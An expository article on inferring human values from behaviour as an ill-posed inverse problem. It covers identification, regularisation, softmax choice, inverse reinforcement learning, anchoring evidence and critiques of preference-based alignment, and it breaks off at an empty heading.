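# Inferring human values from behaviour as an ill-posed inverse problem

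## What it means to infer goals from behaviour

Inferring human values from behaviour means working out what people want from what they do. Economists do this when they estimate how workers weigh competing job offers. Engineers do it when they want a machine to pursue the aims of a skilled driver or pilot. AI researchers have taken it up because it is hard to specify by hand what a machine should aim for, even for a job as simple as cleaning a table. The data record people's actions and circumstances but not their wants, so researchers have to reason backwards from effects to causes. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem. Some inverse problems have many equally good answers however much data one collects, and inferring values is one of them unless one assumes something about how values produce behaviour.

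### The parts of a decision

A driver going to work each morning can choose between a coast road, a motorway and the back streets. Economists and machine-learning researchers describe choices like hers with the same model, the Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain this model in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields.

A state is her situation, including the junction, the hour and the traffic ahead. An action is something she can do there, such as turning onto the motorway. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after she acts. For example, taking the motorway at eight might lead to a jam one morning in five. The reward is a number for each action in each state. It represents what she values, which could be minutes saved, a view of the sea, or not having to merge between lorries. A discount factor β between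 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With β = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1 today.

An action is worth its own reward plus the discounted worth of the situations it tends to lead to:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of the next state)

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and Q the total worth of the action. An observer can mistake a high Q for a high r. Our driver may take an ugly slip road every day because it leads to the coast. The slip road has a low r and a high Q, but someone who saw only that turn could easily conclude that she likes slip roads.

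Behaviour can show only her policy, which is the rule, or the set of probabilities, by which she acts in each state. After a year of watching, an observer might know that she takes the coast road on two dry mornings out of three without knowing why.

Her planner maps her reward to her policy, and it includes her rationality, beliefs and biases. If her planner is perfectly rational, she always picks the action with the highest Q. A second driver with the same tastes might behave differently because of a false belief that the motorway is always jammed. Two drivers can also want different things, plan differently and still take the same road every day, so an observer cannot distinguish them by behaviour alone. Any method for inferring values therefore needs a forward model, which is an assumed account of how rewards, beliefs and the planner produce the data.

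### Forward and inverse problems

The forward problem is to compute the policy from the reward and the planner. This is often laborious, but there is one answer once the planner is fixed. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the policy. According to the textbook *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020), inverse problems arise wherever one cannot measure a quantity directly and has to infer it by comparing observations with the output of a model. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the case of behaviour in the same way, with a log that contains states, actions and next states but not the reward.

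A problem is well-posed if a solution exists, the solution is unique, and small changes in the data cause only small changes in the solution. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (2018) credits the three conditions to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard.

A toy case shows all three failures. Someone wants to know two numbers, x and y, and has a device that reports only their sum:

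x + y = 10

Suppose a device reports the sum x + y and reads exactly 10. The pair 3 and 7 fits, but so does 12 and −2, so uniqueness fails even though the reading has no error. If a second reading of the same sum is 10.1, no pair satisfies both equations exactly, so existence fails. To illustrate instability, suppose the second reading comes instead from a device that reports x + 1.001y. If it reads 10.003, the only solution is x = 7 and y = 3. An error of one part in ten thousand, which moves that reading to 10.004, changes the solution to x = 6 and y = 4, increasing y by a third.

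More data help with some of these problems but not others. Noise in readings of the sum is ordinary sampling error, and the average of a thousand readings will be close to 10. But even a billion readings wouldn't show how the 10 divides between x and y. Better data do help with instability, though perhaps very slowly. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of these ideas in econometrics, notes that the error of an estimate normally shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but in severely unstable problems it may shrink only with the logarithm. Halving the error takes four times the data at the normal rate, but at the logarithmic rate it requires squaring the sample size, for example from a thousand observations to a million.

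The two fields use the word "ill-posed" for different failures. In Lewbel's survey it describes problems whose answer is unique but unstable. In papers on learning values it usually means that the answer is not unique. For example, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the recovery of rewards ill-posed because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Learned reconstruction methods for inverse problems* (2023) distinguishes the two failures, which is safer because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

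A rough count suggests that the driver's behaviour may not determine a unique reward. Suppose she can be in ten states, with three roads open in each. Her policy then has twenty free numbers, two probabilities per state, because the three must sum to one. Her reward has thirty, one for each road in each state. Her beliefs about where each road leads would add hundreds more.

### Regularisation picks an answer

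Mathematicians have a standard way of getting a single stable answer out of an ill-posed problem. They call it regularisation, and its usual form goes back to work by Andrey Tikhonov and David Phillips in the early 1960s. One looks for the unknown u that minimises

(misfit between the model's output for u and the data) + α × R(u)

where R is a penalty on answers that seem implausible beforehand and α sets how much the penalty counts. With a suitable penalty, as *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025) sets out, the new problem meets all of Hadamard's conditions.

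Applied to x + y = 10 with a very small α, this gives x = 5 and y = 5 under the penalty x² + y², and x = 8 and y = 2 under the penalty x² + 4y². Both answers fit the reading very well. If the true pair is 3 and 7, both are wrong, and measuring the sum again won't reveal the error. The penalty selects an answer but provides no evidence that it is the true one. *Learned reconstruction methods for inverse problems* says that the classical squared penalty reflects an idea that the solution ought to be small. *Low Complexity Regularization of Linear Inverse Problems* (2014) describes the whole procedure as restricting the search to solutions already considered plausible.

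Using a penalty to choose among solutions that fit the data can be reasonable. For example, someone who reconstructs medical scans knows a lot about what organs look like, and a surgeon may later find out whether the image was right. But nobody has a collection of true human reward functions to check a penalty against.

Most algorithms that infer rewards also work this way. Rawat and Rust describe them as different principles for selecting one reward from a class of rewards that all explain the behaviour equally well. An early proposal was to pick the reward under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by the widest margin. Seven years later, other researchers showed that this rule amounts to a prior belief that rewards are sparse, with most of them at or near zero, which is a claim about people and could be false.

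### Identification: the example of supply and demand

Econometricians have the most precise vocabulary for failures of uniqueness, and much of it grew out of one example, the market for a single good. Buyers want less as the price rises and sellers offer more. The price and quantity that anyone can observe lie where the two curves cross. Suppose the true curves are

demand: q = 12 − 2p + u

supply: q = p + v

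where q is the quantity, p the price, and u and v are random shifts that average zero and that nobody observes. Each week adds one crossing point, and after some years there is a cloud of points around a price of 4 and a quantity of 4.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed why the cloud does not reveal the curves. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagines a person who knows the true equations and, "taking delight in fraud", mixes them. Two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation gives

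q = 8 − p + (2u + v)/3

This curve slopes downwards, as a demand curve should, and fits every observed point, but it makes buyers seem half as sensitive to price as they really are. Adding one fifth of the demand equation to four fifths of the supply equation gives a false supply curve, with a slope of 0.4 where the true slope is 1. No number of observations would reveal that these curves are false. An extra assumption might, such as that shifts in demand and supply are independent of each other, but it would need to be justified.

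Now let the good be a crop, so that rainfall r raises the supply:

supply: q = p + r + v

On average, the curves cross at a price of 4 and a quantity of 4 when r = 0, at 3 and 6 when r = 3, and at 2 and 8 when r = 6. Rain moves only the supply curve, so all three points lie on the demand curve, and buyers want two more units each time the price falls by one. A mixture of the supply and demand equations can no longer be mistaken for the demand equation, because it would include rainfall, which does not affect demand directly. Identifying the supply curve would still require something that moves only demand, such as buyers' income.

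This inference works only if rain affects supply and does not affect demand. If wet weather also keeps shoppers at home, the three points do not lie on one demand curve, but the same arithmetic will still produce a slope, with no sign of the error. Koopmans insists that every such inference depends on the model being right.

Practice came before theory here. According to Lewbel, the economist Philip Wright noticed in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve traced out by shifting demand. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) describes how, in an appendix to a 1928 book, Wright used weather conditions to estimate the demand for oils and butter.

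The definitions from this work apply unchanged to human values. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same data. A quantity is identified if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Otherwise, the data and assumptions narrow it only to an identified set, which contains every value of the quantity that fits both. Koopmans strictly separates identification from statistical estimation by assuming that the analyst already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, so any remaining ambiguity cannot be due to a small sample.

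Identification also applies to individual quantities, so the data can determine part of an answer. In another of Koopmans's examples, demand depends on this year's income and last year's. The data determine the relative effects of the two incomes, but not the effect of price. For the driver, the counterpart of rainfall might be a road closure, which changes where her actions lead but, one hopes, not her tastes.

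### Softmax choice and the Bradley–Terry model

People rarely do the same thing every time, so a forward model has to allow for some variation. The usual device is softmax choice, which economists call logit choice and others Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / (sum of exp(Q(b)/σ) over all options b)

σ sets how random the choices are. Say the coast road is worth 2 to the driver, the motorway 1 and the back streets 0, with σ = 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so she takes the coast road with probability 7.39/11.11, or about 67 percent. At σ = 0.5 that rises to 87 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as σ goes to zero.

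Adding 5 to all three values leaves the probabilities unchanged, as does doubling both the values and σ. So even when softmax is the correct model, her choices determine only the differences between the options' values, measured in units of σ.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is softmax choice between two options. It is the usual model for the comparisons in which a person reads two answers from an AI system and marks the better one:

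P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A has a reward of 1.5 and answer B a reward of 0.3, the difference is 1.2 and the model predicts that people will choose A about 77 percent of the time.

The formula does not settle why the driver sometimes takes the motorway. Economists usually assume that she always picks what is best for her that morning, but that the observer cannot see all her reasons, such as a parcel she has to drop off. Much machine-learning work instead assumes that she receives a bonus for varying her choices. Kang proves that the two accounts imply the same policy and the same distribution of data when their scales are set to match. Other researchers treat the motorway trips as mistakes. The distinction hardly matters for predicting traffic, but it matters a lot for deciding what the driver would want a machine to do on her behalf, because the machine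 ought to respect a good reason and correct a mistake.

### Where the field came from

The idea of inferring what people want from their choices is older than these methods. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on what people buy at given prices, without appeal to inner satisfaction. This approach became known as revealed preference. In control engineering, Rudolf Kalman reversed the usual problem in 1964 by starting with a rule for steering a simple linear system and asking which cost functions the rule would minimise. Daniel McFadden gave economists a statistical model of one-off choices among a few options in 1973. John Rust extended it to choices with consequences over time in a 1987 study of when to replace bus engines.

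Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. It infers a reward from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximise a reward that somebody has supplied. Ng and Russell wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward for training a capable machine. Economists had mostly wanted to predict how people would respond to a new tax or price, but for years the two groups worked on nearly the same equations under different names.

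The methods now run at a larger scale than was available for any of this earlier work. In what Rawat and Rust believe to be the largest published application, researchers at Google fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps, and the quality of the recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 percent. This improvement shows that the function is useful for recommending routes, but it is much weaker evidence that the function captures what drivers value, because any observationally equivalent reward function would have recommended the same routes on the same roads.

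## Deciding what is to be recovered and what it is for

A reward function that is good enough for recommending routes may be useless for judging whether a new bypass would make drivers better off. The first step in setting up or judging a value-learning method is therefore to decide what the inferred values are for. Skalse and Abate (2024) make the same distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Any reward that helps will do for imitating a person, but understanding a person requires knowing their real preferences.

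### Four uses and what each requires

The least demanding use is to predict or imitate people in circumstances where we have already observed them. This requires only the policy. If the driver takes the coast road on 67 percent of mornings, a program that copies this frequency predicts her as well as any program could. A reward function is at most a convenient way to fill in situations for which the log has few examples.

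Economists more often want to predict what people will do after something changes, for example when roadworks cause more jams on the motorway. Nobody has observed the driver's policy under the roadworks, so the analyst has to compute it from a reward, a set of beliefs and a planner. Each of these can be wrong as long as the combination gives the right policy. For example, a model could exactly reverse the driver's tastes and use a planner that looks for the worst option according to those reversed tastes. Its predictions would match those of the correct model, with or without the roadworks.

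If we used that model to decide whether the roadworks are good or bad for her, we would get every answer backwards. To judge which of two outcomes is better for someone, we have to separate the reward from the planner. When chance is involved, knowing how a person ranks the outcomes isn't enough. Someone who prefers the coast road to the motorway and the motorway to the back streets might or might not give up the motorway for an even chance of the other two.

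The most demanding use is to have a machine pursue what she wants better than she could herself. The machine may use roads she doesn't know, or rearrange her day so that she travels at ten. It will reach situations in which nobody has seen her act, and the inferred reward has to be good enough there too. Errors also do more harm, because a machine that searches hard for high reward tends to find situations where the inferred reward is higher than the true one.

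The driver's attitude to time can also make it harder to infer the reward. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet would wait from day 30 to day 31 for the same extra $10. No constant discount factor produces this pattern, which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. Although one could still imitate such people, Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* shows that their behaviour generally contains too little information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

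| Use | What one must identify | What can stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Predict or imitate in the same circumstances | The policy | The reasons behind it |
| Predict in changed circumstances | The policy under the new conditions | How much of it comes from the reward and how much from the planner |
| Judge which outcome is better for the person | The order of the outcomes by the person's reward, and the size of the differences if chance is involved | The rewards of outcomes that nobody is comparing |
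| Do better than the person could | The best policy for the person's reward, given everything the machine can do | Differences between rewards that leave the same policy best |

### When two rewards count as the same

The last column of the table rests on an idea that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, made precise. Nobody needs to know a reward exactly if all the remaining candidates lead to the same result. Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward R would produce in unlimited quantity, and let g(R) be whatever one wants to compute from R, such as a recommended road. The data are sufficient for the use if, for every pair of rewards,

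f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Any two rewards that the data cannot separate must give the same answer. Skalse and colleagues group together rewards that produce the same data under f, and call this grouping the ambiguity of the data. They also group together rewards that give the same answer under g, and call this grouping the ambiguity tolerance of the use. The data are good enough when each of f's groups fits entirely inside one of g's.

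Suppose that the driver always takes her best road, and consider two rewards for the coast road, the motorway and the back streets: (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Both predict that she takes the coast road every day, so they are interchangeable for recommending a road for tomorrow unless the coast road floods. In that case, the motorway is best under the first reward and the back streets are best under the second.

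A driver who follows softmax choice reveals more about her reward. With σ = 1, she takes the motorway on 24 percent of mornings under one reward and on 9 percent under the other, so a long enough log distinguishes the two rewards. This helps only if her lapses follow the softmax formula. Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise would not reveal how strongly she prefers one road to another.

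They find that, for most of the kinds of data they analyse, the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter if one wants to compute an optimal policy for the environment in which the data arose. The notable exception is a set of error-free comparisons, which give only a ranking and so can't settle choices that involve chance.

The reassurance disappears when the environment changes. Let the driver's reward depend on where an action leads as well as on the action, and ignore everything that happens later in the journey. Say a clear motorway is worth 2 to her and a jammed one −3. With a jam one morning in five, the motorway is worth

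0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1

A false reward could give 0 to a clear motorway and 5 to a jam. Like the true reward, it makes the motorway worth 1 overall, so no amount of watching her on these roads would show that it is false. If roadworks then raise the chance of a jam to four in five, the motorway is worth −2 under the true reward and 4 under the false one. With the coast road still at 2, the back streets at 0 and σ = 1, the true reward predicts that she will use the motorway on fewer than 2 percent of mornings, and the false one predicts 87 percent.

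Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen on any scale. For any pattern of expected rewards in the new environment, however absurd, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and produces exactly that pattern wherever the transition probabilities have changed. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the next state, as they do in the example. Most people would immediately reject the idea that a driver loves traffic jams, using knowledge about drivers that isn't in the log.

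Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the test is hard to apply outside simple cases and gives only a yes or a no. Suppose the data leave two candidates, (2, 1.9, 0) and (1.9, 2, 0). The best road differs between them, so the test fails, but a wrong recommendation would lose the driver only 0.1 in reward. If the second candidate were (−5, 2, 0), recommending the coast road could lose her 7, and the test would fail in the same way. Lazzati and Metelli therefore define a loss for each use. For imitation, it is the gap in total reward between the person and the copy. For planning in a new environment, it is the shortfall from the best policy available there. If nobody has settled on a use, the loss is the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. This is a good reason to settle on a use early, since inferring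 a reward that will serve any use is a very hard problem.

### Preferences that people make up when asked

All of this assumes that the person has a true reward. *Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, presents some of the best-known evidence against this. In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and a box of Belgian chocolates. Each student said whether they would buy each item for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay for it. A random device could turn either answer into a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

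Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $55.64 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.09. For the ordinary wine, the averages were $27.91 and $8.64. Across the six products, students with above-median numbers offered between 57 and 107 percent more than those with below-median numbers. As *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* points out, the numbers are assigned by chance, so the groups should not differ in their tastes or their knowledge of wine. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

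Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. A student asked whether they would buy it at $25 says yes, for whatever reason, and then treats that answer as a precedent, so the better wine must be worth more than $25. The student's choices are consistent from then on, and an observer who saw only those choices would infer orderly preferences.

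Unfamiliarity with the goods doesn't seem to explain the effect. In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant noise through headphones and then set a price for hearing it again. They asked for about 60 cents on average if they had first considered an offer of 50 cents, and about 40 cents if they had first considered 10. They already knew what the noise was like, and the effect did not fade with repeated experience.

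Later work suggests that the effects in the first experiment were unusually large. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List also reported a failure to replicate, though Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that those results were entirely consistent with the original. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the arbitrary number and the stated price, falling to 0.21 when the number was openly random. The correlations in the original product experiment ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger analysis covering all sorts of judgements, reports a large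 effect overall but a smaller one or none for random numbers.

A correlation of 0.21 means the random number accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in prices. So most people probably bring something fairly stable to the question, but not an exact price.

This changes what an analyst can hope to identify. There is a fact about whether a student prefers the keyboard to the trackball, but there may be no fact about what the keyboard is worth to the student in dollars. An analyst can include the anchor in the forward model and look for quantities that stay the same whatever the anchor is. Random anchors help with this, as rainfall did with the demand curve, because they change the stated price and there is no reason to expect them to change the underlying taste.

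### The case against preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a more basic problem than unstable prices. A preference, on this account, only ranks two options and leaves out why someone prefers one of them. People form preferences from reasons and from richer concepts such as honesty, beauty or health. Two people may prefer the same film to another, one person because it is funnier and the other because it is shorter, and a machine would need to know their reasons to choose what to suggest next.

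Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that one number can represent everything a person values. Someone might have to choose between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom. It may be that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either. They call this a preferential gap, and a reward function cannot express it. Values that extend over time, such as keeping a promise, are also hard to represent with a reward that adds up step by step, unless each state records the relevant history.

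"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. For a general-purpose assistant, it proposes aligning the system with standards appropriate to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

If they are right, an analyst has to identify a different object, perhaps a partial ordering or several separate scales, and can ask which data would reveal it. Suppose someone wavers evenly between the two countries. Under softmax choice, the countries have equal value, but a preferential gap would produce the same behaviour. Philosophers have long distinguished the two cases by adding a small sum of money to one option. If the options were exactly equal, the money should decide the choice, and if they were incomparable, the person may go on wavering. Changing the offer might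 therefore settle the question, which more observations of the original choice would never do.

Agreed standards also leave part of the inverse problem unsolved, because people's verdicts on what a good assistant should have done are themselves data, and several standards may fit them. But people can state and argue over a standard openly, so less depends on inference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that treating people as making sensible use of limited time and attention may ease the identification problem. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about the planner and needs its own support.

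### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026) makes a more sweeping objection in *The Specification Trap*, arguing that no method based on optimising a formal statement of values can keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous. The argument combines three philosophical problems. David Hume observed that facts alone never entail what ought to be. Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. The third problem is that any fixed encoding of values will fit badly in a world that the AI system itself has changed. For example, people may train a system to be transparent, defined as explaining itself clearly, and later find that its clear explanations don't match its internal processing. The original encoding didn't distinguish clear explanations from faithful ones because nobody had needed that distinction before.

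Spizzirri claims that the remedies undermine one another. Weighing several values requires grounds for the weights, which the data can't supply. Learning the weights from data requires people's choices to converge, which conflicting values prevent. Continual retraining only produces a sequence of encodings with the same defects.

Spizzirri's argument about facts and values is close to a statement of non-identification. Spizzirri notes that a person may pick one answer over another out of deep conviction, on a whim, to conform, or through misunderstanding, and that the recorded choice is identical in each case. Econometricians would agree that the data can't distinguish these cases and would ask what added assumption would make that possible. Spizzirri replies that such an assumption is itself an unstated value commitment. That seems correct, but an identification analysis requires the analyst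 to state the assumption explicitly, so others can see how much of the answer depends on it.

Spizzirri's argument from plural values doesn't count specially against learned rewards. It holds that a system must resolve conflicts between values whenever it acts and cannot do so without loss, but this is also true of people and institutions. The argument about changing concepts is harder to answer. The roadworks example supports it, since it shows that a reward that fits old circumstances perfectly can fail in new ones. If Spizzirri is right, identification results hold only for a stated range of circumstances, and one has to redo the analysis when that range changes. Spizzirri describes the trap as a ceiling on these methods and accepts that they have great practical value below it.

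### Values that somebody has to define

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has similar worries but draws a more constructive conclusion. In 2018 he and Sören Mindermann proved that no one can separate a person's values from their irrationality using only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. He later proposed a research agenda for synthesising a person's values, which involves choices that no observation could settle. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that people must supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of synthesis, while the AI does most of the inferring.

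The procedure starts from what Armstrong calls partial preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* explains these as simple judgements that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. The procedure sorts them by level, with wishes about one's own wishes above ordinary wishes, and combines them from the top down into a utility function, which gives each whole history of the world a single score. The driver might prefer speed on a weekday and the sea view on a Sunday, and also wish that she cared less about speed. The procedure determines how much that last wish counts against her weekday preference for speed.

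On this view, there is no finished set of true values against which to check the result. One can still ask two questions about identification: whether the data determine the partial preferences that go into the procedure, and which conclusions change when the procedure's optional choices are varied. If every reasonable way of combining the driver's judgements favours a quieter route on Sundays, it hardly matters that somebody had to define her values. But if a slight change to one weight reverses the answer, that answer came mostly from whoever set the weight.

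### Ambitious and narrow value learning

The strength of these objections depends largely on how much one is trying to learn. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the ambitious goal as learning an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI system could maximise it and make the world better than people could on their own. The essay assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place people in simulated worlds with false memories. It still treats the idea as doubtful, because doing better than people requires a model of the mistakes they make.

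A proposal in the discussion beneath the essay tries to avoid this. An AI would first learn how people want their lives to go, give them a safe place to think, and then learn their values from the lives they go on to lead. The essay's author answers that this too contains a model of mistakes, in which people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. They could easily be wrong about that as well. Another participant worries that the order in which someone hears two convincing moral arguments may change the goals they end up with. Even starting from the person as they are today might not settle what their future values will be.

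Defenders of the ambitious project reasonably argue that even if no true utility function exists, one could rank all possible courses of action and choose a utility function that makes the best of them optimal. A critic in the same discussion objects that "best" brings back the problem of saying what counts as a mistake. The defenders also note that a small error in the target might do only a little harm, though this depends on where the error lies and how hard the machine optimises.

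Narrow value learning means learning what someone wants in a particular task or domain, such as how they like their inbox sorted or which roads they prefer. It doesn't require a complete account of a good life, and people can often correct the result when they see it. It can also go beyond imitation, since a route planner can find a better road than the driver knew about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning in such settings, and Spizzirri's argument doesn't rule it out.

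A narrow task still needs a forward model, and it is easy to go beyond the task without noticing. A reward learned from a driver's commute may be adequate for recommending her route to work. If a city used the same reward to decide which roads to build, it would be applying the reward to circumstances in which she has never driven, and the log of her commute might be compatible with almost any answer.

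## Finding which rewards fit the same behaviour when rationality is assumed

The log of a driver's commute fits many rewards, even under generous assumptions. Suppose she plans rationally, the analyst knows her planner and discount factor, and she and the analyst both know the true chance of a jam on each road. Suppose too that the log is endless, so the analyst knows her policy exactly. The analyst still can't identify her reward, the only unknown, but can describe precisely which rewards remain possible.

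### Private shocks and entropy bonuses

Economists explain the driver's varied choices with a model called dynamic discrete choice. Her reward for a road is the sum of r(s, a), which depends on circumstances the analyst can see, and a private shock, which stands for the reasons only she knows. Each morning, the model draws a new shock for each road from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. She always takes the road with the highest total of Q plus shock.

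Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning has no private shocks. The driver's bonus for varying her choices is σ times the entropy of her choice probabilities, which is zero if she always takes the same road and greatest if she takes every road equally often.

Kang's proof that the two accounts predict the same behaviour runs as follows. Take σ = 1 and start with the shocks. Her best total is below some number x only if the total for every road is below x, so one multiplies the separate chances. The product of several Gumbel curves is another Gumbel curve, and this makes the arithmetic unusually clean. If the shocks average zero, the best total averages

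V(s) = log(sum of exp(Q(s, b)) over all actions b)

and the chance that action a comes out on top is exp(Q(s, a)) divided by the same sum, which is softmax choice.

In the entropy model, she chooses her probabilities q(a) to maximise the average of Q plus the entropy. At the maximum, Q(s, a) − log q(a) has to be the same for every action, since otherwise she could gain by shifting a little probability from one to another. So q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), which is softmax choice again. Putting these probabilities back into the formula gives the same V(s) as before. In both models, then,

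Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[V(s')]

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

where s' is the next state, E averages over the next states that the action might lead to, and π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in s. Because β is below 1, each reward gives exactly one solution. The same reward therefore produces the same policy and the same log in both models.

If we ignore the rest of the journey, V is 2.41 for the driver who values the coast road at 2, the motorway at 1 and the back streets at 0. The roads contribute 1.58 of this on average. Economists interpret the other 0.83 as the average worth of the private reasons she acts on, while in the entropy model it is her bonus for varying her route. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy, though they mention that others have reinterpreted entropy as the cost of finding out about one's options.

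*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that two methods may generate the same policy while giving the reward and the shocks different meanings. The difference matters when somebody intervenes. If a city made her take the coast road every morning, she would get 2 each time. Under either model, she would lose 0.41. But if her trips on the other roads were slips, with no private reason or bonus behind them, she was getting only 1.58 before and would gain 0.42 from the rule.

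### Choice probabilities reveal only differences

Even an analyst who has settled what the randomness means still has to find the reward. The natural first step is to work back from the policy to Q. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula for two actions and subtracting gives

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

V(s) drops out because it is the same for both actions. The driver takes the coast road on 66.5 percent of mornings and the motorway on 24.5 percent, a ratio of 2.72. The logarithm of that ratio is 1, so the coast road is worth 1 more to her than the motorway. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller made this step a standard tool of econometrics in 1993.

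In a one-off choice, a difference in Q is a difference in reward, and only the overall level is missing. When choices have consequences, the difference is a sum of two parts:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = (difference in immediate reward) + β × (difference in the expected V of the next state)

The analyst knows the total on the left but neither of its parts, as in the earlier equation x + y = 10. If the driver prefers the slip road by 1, she may like the road itself or where it leads.

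### The walk to the park

A small example shows how much the rewards that fit the same behaviour can differ. Ruth is at home. Each period she can stay there, for a reward of 1, or walk to the park, for a reward of 0. Once in the park, she remains there and receives a reward of 3 every period. Her discount factor is 0.5.

Being in the park is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... = 6, so walking there is worth 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3. If she stays at home for one period and then walks, she gets 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Ruth walks at once if she always does what is best, but only 55 percent of the time if she follows softmax choice with σ = 1.

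Omar also gets 1 for staying at home, but he gets 3 for walking and nothing in the park. Walking is worth 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 to him, and staying for one period before walking is worth 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. These values are the same as Ruth's, so Omar also walks at once if he always does what is best, and 55 percent of the time under softmax choice. No amount of watching them would therefore reveal that Ruth walks because she wants to be in the park, while Omar walks because he enjoys walking.

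Now suppose the council reroutes the path so that it leads back home. Walking still gives Ruth a reward of 0 and now only brings her back home, so she does better to stay. Omar keeps walking because he still gets his reward of 3. Under softmax choice, Ruth walks the new path 27 percent of the time and Omar 88 percent.

Ruth and Omar would also disagree about a friend's offer to set them down in the park without the walk. If both always do what is best and the old path is open, accepting would raise Ruth's prospects from 3 to 6 and lower Omar's from 3 to 0. The friend could not tell from their past behaviour which of them would be grateful.

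### Shaping potentials

Omar's reward comes from Ruth's by a general recipe. Attach a number Φ(s), the shaping potential, to each state, and define a new reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s')]

(Some papers write the potential with the opposite sign.) With Φ(home) = 0 and Φ(park) = −6, the recipe turns Ruth's rewards into Omar's:

staying at home: 1 + 0 − 0.5 × 0 = 1

walking: 0 + 0 − 0.5 × (−6) = 3

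a period in the park: 3 − 6 − 0.5 × (−6) = 0

The recipe preserves behaviour for any potential, and the proof takes a few lines. Guess that under the new reward every Q(s, a) rises by Φ(s). Since all the actions in a state rise by the same amount, V(s) rises by Φ(s) as well. To check the guess, put it into the equation for Q:

r̃(s, a) + βE[V(s') + Φ(s')]

= r(s, a) + Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s')] + βE[V(s')] + βE[Φ(s')]

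= Q(s, a) + Φ(s)

The two terms in Φ(s') cancel, so the guess solves the equation, which has only one solution. The differences in value between actions haven't changed, so the policy hasn't either. The same argument works for someone who always takes the best action, with a maximum in place of the logarithm of the sum. It also covers the Boltzmann-rational person, whom Skalse and Abate analyse separately. This person makes the current choice by softmax but plans as if every later choice will be perfect.

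Along any path, the discounted additions to the reward are Φ(s₀) − βΦ(s₁) in the first period, β[Φ(s₁) − βΦ(s₂)] in the second, and so on. Every potential except Φ(s₀) is added once and subtracted once, so the total changes by Φ(s₀) whichever path the agent takes. The agent can't affect this amount because it depends only on the starting state.

### The converse

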